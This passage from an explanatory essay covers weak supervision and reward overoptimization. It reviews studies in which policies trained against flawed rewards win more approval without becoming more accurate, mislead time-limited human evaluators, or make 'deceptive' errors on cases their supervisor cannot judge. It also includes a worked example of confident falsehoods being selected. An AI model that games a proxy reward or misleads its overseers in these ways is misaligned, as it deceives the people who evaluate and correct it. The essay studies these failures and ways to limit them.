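Wang's experiments don't test the most worrying case, in which the policy is more capable than its judge. In seven of the table's eight rows the judge is larger than the policy, and in the eighth they are the same size. He added one smaller judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, but it solved about as many of the problems as the policy it judged. A test of weak supervision would need a policy that can solve many problems its judge cannot, and so can write wrong solutions whose flaws the judge cannot detect.

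### How much optimization can the comparisons support?

The amount of preference data also limits how far a policy can usefully optimize. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived a limit that depends on both the number of comparisons, $M$, and the KL budget, $K$.

They assume that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ draws is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. Choosing it costs a KL of about $\log n$, so a budget of $K$ can buy a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons set a separate limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and only some share $p$ of them is relevant to a given prompt. At best, the data can identify the best of about $2pM$ answers. The gain can't exceed either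 limit:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With 10,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the logarithm is 5.3, so the gain can't exceed $3.3\sigma$, even with a KL budget above 5.3. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to $4.5\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues proved that some sets of comparisons come within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise.

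They tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers from a single 4-billion-parameter policy. They then used each proxy to pick the best of $n$ new answers to each test prompt, with $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$. They also tried reweighting the answers by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

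A constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in $M$ explained only about half. But with the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from more varied prompts.

The close fit is surprising because the theory leaves out most of what a reward model does. It assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so a reward model could learn nothing about one explanation of the moon illusion from a comparison of two others. Real reward models are useful because they generalize to new answers, and all the test answers in this experiment were new.

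The formula has no term for the policy's capability, and the experiment neither trained the policy nor varied its size. Capability could still have an effect through $\sigma$. If a larger policy's answers are all of similar quality, $\sigma$ is small and choosing among them helps less, which would fit the smaller gain of the 6-billion-parameter policy in 2022. A policy that occasionally writes a very persuasive wrong answer violates the theory's assumptions more dangerously, because its proxy scores would have rare, extreme errors.

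The labels were also better than a weak supervisor's would be, because they came from the gold model itself. In the noisy version, about a third of them were different, but only at random. More comparisons average out random errors, but not the consistent errors of a weak supervisor.

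## What happens when a policy is optimized against a reward learned from weak supervision?

It is still unclear whether a policy keeps improving when it trains against a strong reward model that learned from a weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues trained such reward models in 2023 but left optimizing a policy against them to future work. The most closely related experiments had mixed results. Reward models trained only on easy math problems helped identify correct solutions to harder ones. But in a study where the reward approximated the judgments of hurried human evaluators, the policy's answers gained more approval without becoming noticeably more accurate.

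### How errors reach the policy

Errors can enter at two points before the policy starts training. First, the weak supervisor labels some examples incorrectly. Second, the strong reward model trained on those labels corrects some of the mistakes but reproduces others, and it adds a few of its own because its data are limited. The policy then learns only from the reward model's scores.

We can write a score as $\hat r=r^*+e$, where $r^*$ is true quality and $e=e_{\text{copied}}+e_{\text{own}}$ is the total error. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true quality minus its KL penalty. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximizes $J$, and $\hat\pi$ the one that maximizes the learned reward under the same penalty. By definition, $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$ on the learned reward:

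$$J(\hat\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]\ \ge\ J(\pi^*)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e].$$

Rearranging gives a limit on what the errors can cost:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e].$$

A reward error of the same size on every answer does no harm, because it cancels out when two policies are compared. Errors that the student copies from its supervisor and new errors that it makes add up if they favor the same answers, and partly cancel if they don't. These errors are averaged over the answers that the two policies write, and training makes overscored answers more common. Accuracy on held-out comparisons instead reflects errors on a dataset's answers. Le and colleagues found that students usually keep their lead over their supervisors on new datasets, but nobody had selected the answers in those datasets for their high scores.

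### A reward model that is right 99% of the time

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model gives nearly all of them a score equal to their true quality. One answer in 200 is a confident falsehood, such as a polished version of the atmosphere story, with a true quality of 0. The weak supervisor labels these falsehoods as correct, and the reward model has learned to score them 2. It ranks a random pair wrongly only if exactly one of the two answers is a falsehood, which happens in about 1% of pairs, so its accuracy is about 99%.

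Best-of-$n$ picks a falsehood whenever the sample contains one. The chance that it contains none is $0.995^n$, and the best of $n$ ordinary answers has an average quality of $n/(n+1)$. The average quality of the chosen answer is therefore

$$0.995^n\times\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| Answers sampled | Chance of choosing a falsehood | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
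| 4 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 8% | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 27% | 1.26 | 0.71 |
| 256 | 72% | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| 1,024 | 99% | 1.99 | 0.01 |

True quality peaks at about 14 samples. With 256 samples, the chosen answers are worse than answers picked at random, although their average reward-model score is still rising. Held-out labels from the supervisor would not reveal this decline, because the supervisor also prefers the falsehoods. If the supervisor's other labels are right, the reward model agrees with the supervisor on every pair.

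A better reward model delays the decline in quality but doesn't prevent it. If the reward model learned to score nine in ten of the falsehoods correctly, its accuracy would be 99.9%, but quality would still peak at only about 44 samples, up from about 14. Peak quality would rise from 0.87 to 0.96.

### From easy problems to hard ones

The most encouraging evidence comes from math. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They treated levels 1–3 as easy, with solutions and answers available, and levels 4–5 as hard, with only the questions available. They trained reward models on the easy problems and then used them to score solutions to problems at all five levels. Most of these were process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately.

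The reward models helped choose among solutions. A 34-billion-parameter policy answered 43–46% of the test problems correctly by majority vote over 256 solutions, depending on its training data. When the researchers sampled 1,024 solutions and weighted each vote by the reward model's score, the best result was 52.5%. This comparison is rough because the sample sizes differ. The scores helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also helped choose among the 34-billion-parameter policy's solutions.

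Training a 7-billion-parameter policy on the scores helped much less on hard problems when the policy gave one answer per problem. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and iterative DPO repeats DPO on the policy's new solutions.

| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy questions, rewarding correct final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
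| PPO on all questions, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Iterative DPO on easy questions, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Iterative DPO on all questions, with the reward model | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

Based on the percentages, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard. PPO with the reward model therefore solved 23 more easy problems than fine-tuning alone, but only 3 more hard ones. In a second experiment that used step labels from people, it solved 7 more hard problems.

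After hard questions were added to iterative DPO, the policy solved 14 fewer hard problems than after DPO on easy questions alone. Only the reward model scored answers to the added questions. The difference could partly be chance, but it suggests that a reward model can be good at choosing among solutions and still be a poor training target.

This was a favorable case because the answers could be checked. The labels on easy problems were reliable, so the reward model had to extend a correct rule to harder problems. A weak supervisor's labels also teach wrong rules, and Sun and colleagues distinguish their setting from weak-to-strong generalization on the same grounds. They also saved several versions of the policy during training and kept the one with the highest accuracy on validation problems from all five levels. Someone who couldn't solve the hard problems couldn't choose a version this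 way, and keeping the best version hides any later decline in accuracy.

Checkable answers also allow weighted voting, which worked better than best-of-$n$. The researchers suspect that best-of-$n$ suffered from overoptimization. Best-of-$n$ can select a solution because of a single scoring error, but weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so an isolated error matters less. Essays and advice rarely match exactly, so their scores usually can't be combined this way.

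For code, the researchers trained a reward model on introductory problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter policy. On interview-level problems, the share of fully correct programs rose from 3.3% with one sample to 10.7% with this selection. They did not train a policy against this reward model.

### Errors where the supervisor cannot see them

Mistakes are harder to correct when they fall on cases the supervisor doesn't understand. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), Yang and Shen measured how often mistakes fall on such cases when a student is also given a goal that conflicts with the supervisor's. A small model taught a larger one to prefer harmless answers, while the second goal pulled the larger model toward harmful or merely helpful ones.

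They count a model as knowing a pair if, after training on true labels, it gives the correct choice a probability of at least 75%. They then train the student twice on the same weak labels, once with the conflicting goal and once without it. The pairs that the student gets right without the conflict but wrong with it are called the conflict tax. The deception score is the share of those pairs that the strong model knows and the weak model does not:

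$$\text{deception score}=\frac{\text{lost pairs known to the strong model but not the weak one}}{\text{all lost pairs}}.$$

If the second goal costs the student 100 pairs and 40 of them are of this kind, the score is 0.4.

The researchers included conflicting goals to separate new mistakes from those inherited from the weak labels. These labels are most likely to be wrong on pairs the supervisor doesn't know, so any student may make more mistakes there by learning from them. Both students learn from the same weak labels, so comparing them isolates the mistakes caused by the second goal. The researchers also found a similar pattern without a conflict, but they could not tell how much of it came from bad labels. Conflicting goals are also realistic, because developers want models to be both helpful and harmless.

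The explicit version of the conflict rewarded the student for favoring a harmful answer whenever it already leaned that way. The implicit version added 4,000 human comparisons about helpfulness. For reward models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, all the deception scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest model was the supervisor. The scores rose as the gap between the student and its supervisor grew.

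The same pattern appeared in preference optimization, where the student trained with SimPO and saw only which answer the supervisor preferred, without its probability. Experiments with DPO and with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters led to the same main conclusions. Training through an intermediate model lowered the scores, but much of the problem remained.

These results do not show that the students deceived anyone. A stronger student can judge more pairs that its supervisor cannot, so the score would rise even if the losses were spread at random across pairs. Yang and Shen checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the share of such pairs. But weak labels also give less support to the right choice on these pairs, so a second goal can reverse the student's preference more easily. The explicit conflict makes this especially likely, because it applies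 only where the student already favors the harmful answer.

Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not lower the scores, so wrong labels cannot be the whole cause. However, such a dataset contains few pairs that are difficult for the supervisor, so little in it counteracts the second goal on those pairs. A student could therefore produce high scores without representing its supervisor's knowledge.

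### Reinforcement learning on a weak model's labels

In the April 2026 study *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model labeled 5,000 comparisons about safety. Two of the study's four training pipelines trained a reward model on those labels, then used PPO to optimize an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against it. In the other two, the 8-billion-parameter model imitated the answers that the smaller model preferred.

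The researchers used each policy to judge 5,000 held-out pairs of answers. They converted the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token into a confidence between 0 and 1. Their main measure, blind-spot deception, is the share of the strong policy's errors in which it gives the better answer a confidence below 0.25 while the weak policy is unsure (0.25–0.75).

| Dataset and training of the weak policy | Strong policy trained by imitation | Strong policy trained by reinforcement learning |
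|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, imitation | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, RLHF | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF, imitation | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF, RLHF | 4.0% | 7.3% |

Reinforcement learning produced confident errors more often in all four comparisons. But the strong policies chose the worse answer in 47–56% of pairs, so their confidence had almost no relation to which answer was better. When such a policy's confidence spreads out, it makes both confident errors and confident correct choices more often.

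The highest figure, 45.7%, is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The reported counts of confident errors imply that this policy's confidence had a standard deviation of at least 0.16 across the test pairs, but the paper gives 0.117.

The study's main finding is that blind-spot deception was correlated with variance, which measures how much the strong policy's confidence changed when the researchers repeated the weak labeling. Across the eight settings, the rank correlation was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. The researchers suggest using variance as an early warning. Part of the correlation may be built into the measures, because a policy whose confidence stays near 50% has low variance and makes no confident errors. The researchers did not test whether reducing variance would reduce the errors.

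They also prove that the strong model's root-mean-square reward error is at most the weak model's plus the root-mean-square difference between the two models' rewards. But these averages are over the weak policy's answers, so the limit no longer applies once the strong policy starts writing different ones.

Nobody in this study graded the answers that the trained policies wrote, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made them better or worse.

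### When hurried people are the judges

People can also be weak supervisors if they have too little time to check an answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) separates three rewards that researchers often treat as one: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the automatic score that stands in for that person during training.

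In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another from general chat preferences. In the programming task, a model of the same size was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. That reward correlated more strongly with human evaluations (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

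Evaluators then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
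| Reading, chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not simply putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

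Later work casts doubt on the reading results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy could rarely work out the right answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could not check the policy's answer.

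Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the chat-preference reward, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer Llama model and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the previously missing text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the experiment with the other reward model.

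In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend the design by saying that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is a reasonable model of a weak judge, but it does not explain why the policy should also lack the text, since a strong student is supposed to know things that its judge does not. The reading results show that training can make unsupported answers more persuasive, but they leave open whether a policy able to find the right answer would learn to argue for the wrong one.

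The programming result is better evidence, although it has a milder form of the same flaw. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment but would be somewhat surprised if those limits explained most of the effect.

### Limiting the damage

A KL limit restricts how common a rare error can become. In the best-of-$n$ example, the policy initially wrote a falsehood in one of every 200 answers. At a KL divergence of 0.1 from its starting point, that rate could rise to at most 6%, at 1 to about 30%, and at 5.3 to 100%. The limit also restricts improvement, and Raychev and colleagues' story-writing policy did much better with a lighter KL penalty.

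The right penalty therefore depends on how reliable the supervisor's comparisons are. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, lighter penalties helped only when the comparisons were reliable, which a developer with only weak labels cannot check directly.

Early stopping has the same difficulty. Burns and colleagues found that, on language tasks, using weak labels to decide when to stop gave only about a third of the gain from using true labels. When a policy is overoptimized, the reward becomes an unreliable basis for that decision.

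*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) recommends watching for when the training reward levels off. Its experiments used reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards that needed no outside labels. Once the reward had leveled off and test performance was flat, more training was unlikely to help. This check can save computation, but it would miss overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising. A small set of trustworthy labels on the policy's current answers would better indicate when to stop.

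Fresh labels can also correct the reward model, because optimization makes its errors easier to find. In the best-of-$n$ example, a random sample of 100 answers would probably contain at most one false answer. If each answer were instead the highest-scoring of 256 samples, about 72 of the 100 would be false, so an expert could provide many useful corrections with little work.

New labels from the original weak supervisor might only repeat the learned reward's errors. When Afzali et al. and Ye et al. had small judges compare a policy's new answers, training on those labels with DPO helped little or made the policy worse. Lee et al. got better results when a judge as large as the policy scored each new summary during training.

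The human evidence suggests that new labels can also be less reliable than the old ones. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators misjudged more of the programs the model wrote after training than of those it wrote before. A second round of labels from the same people, with the same ten minutes per program, would have contained more errors than the first.
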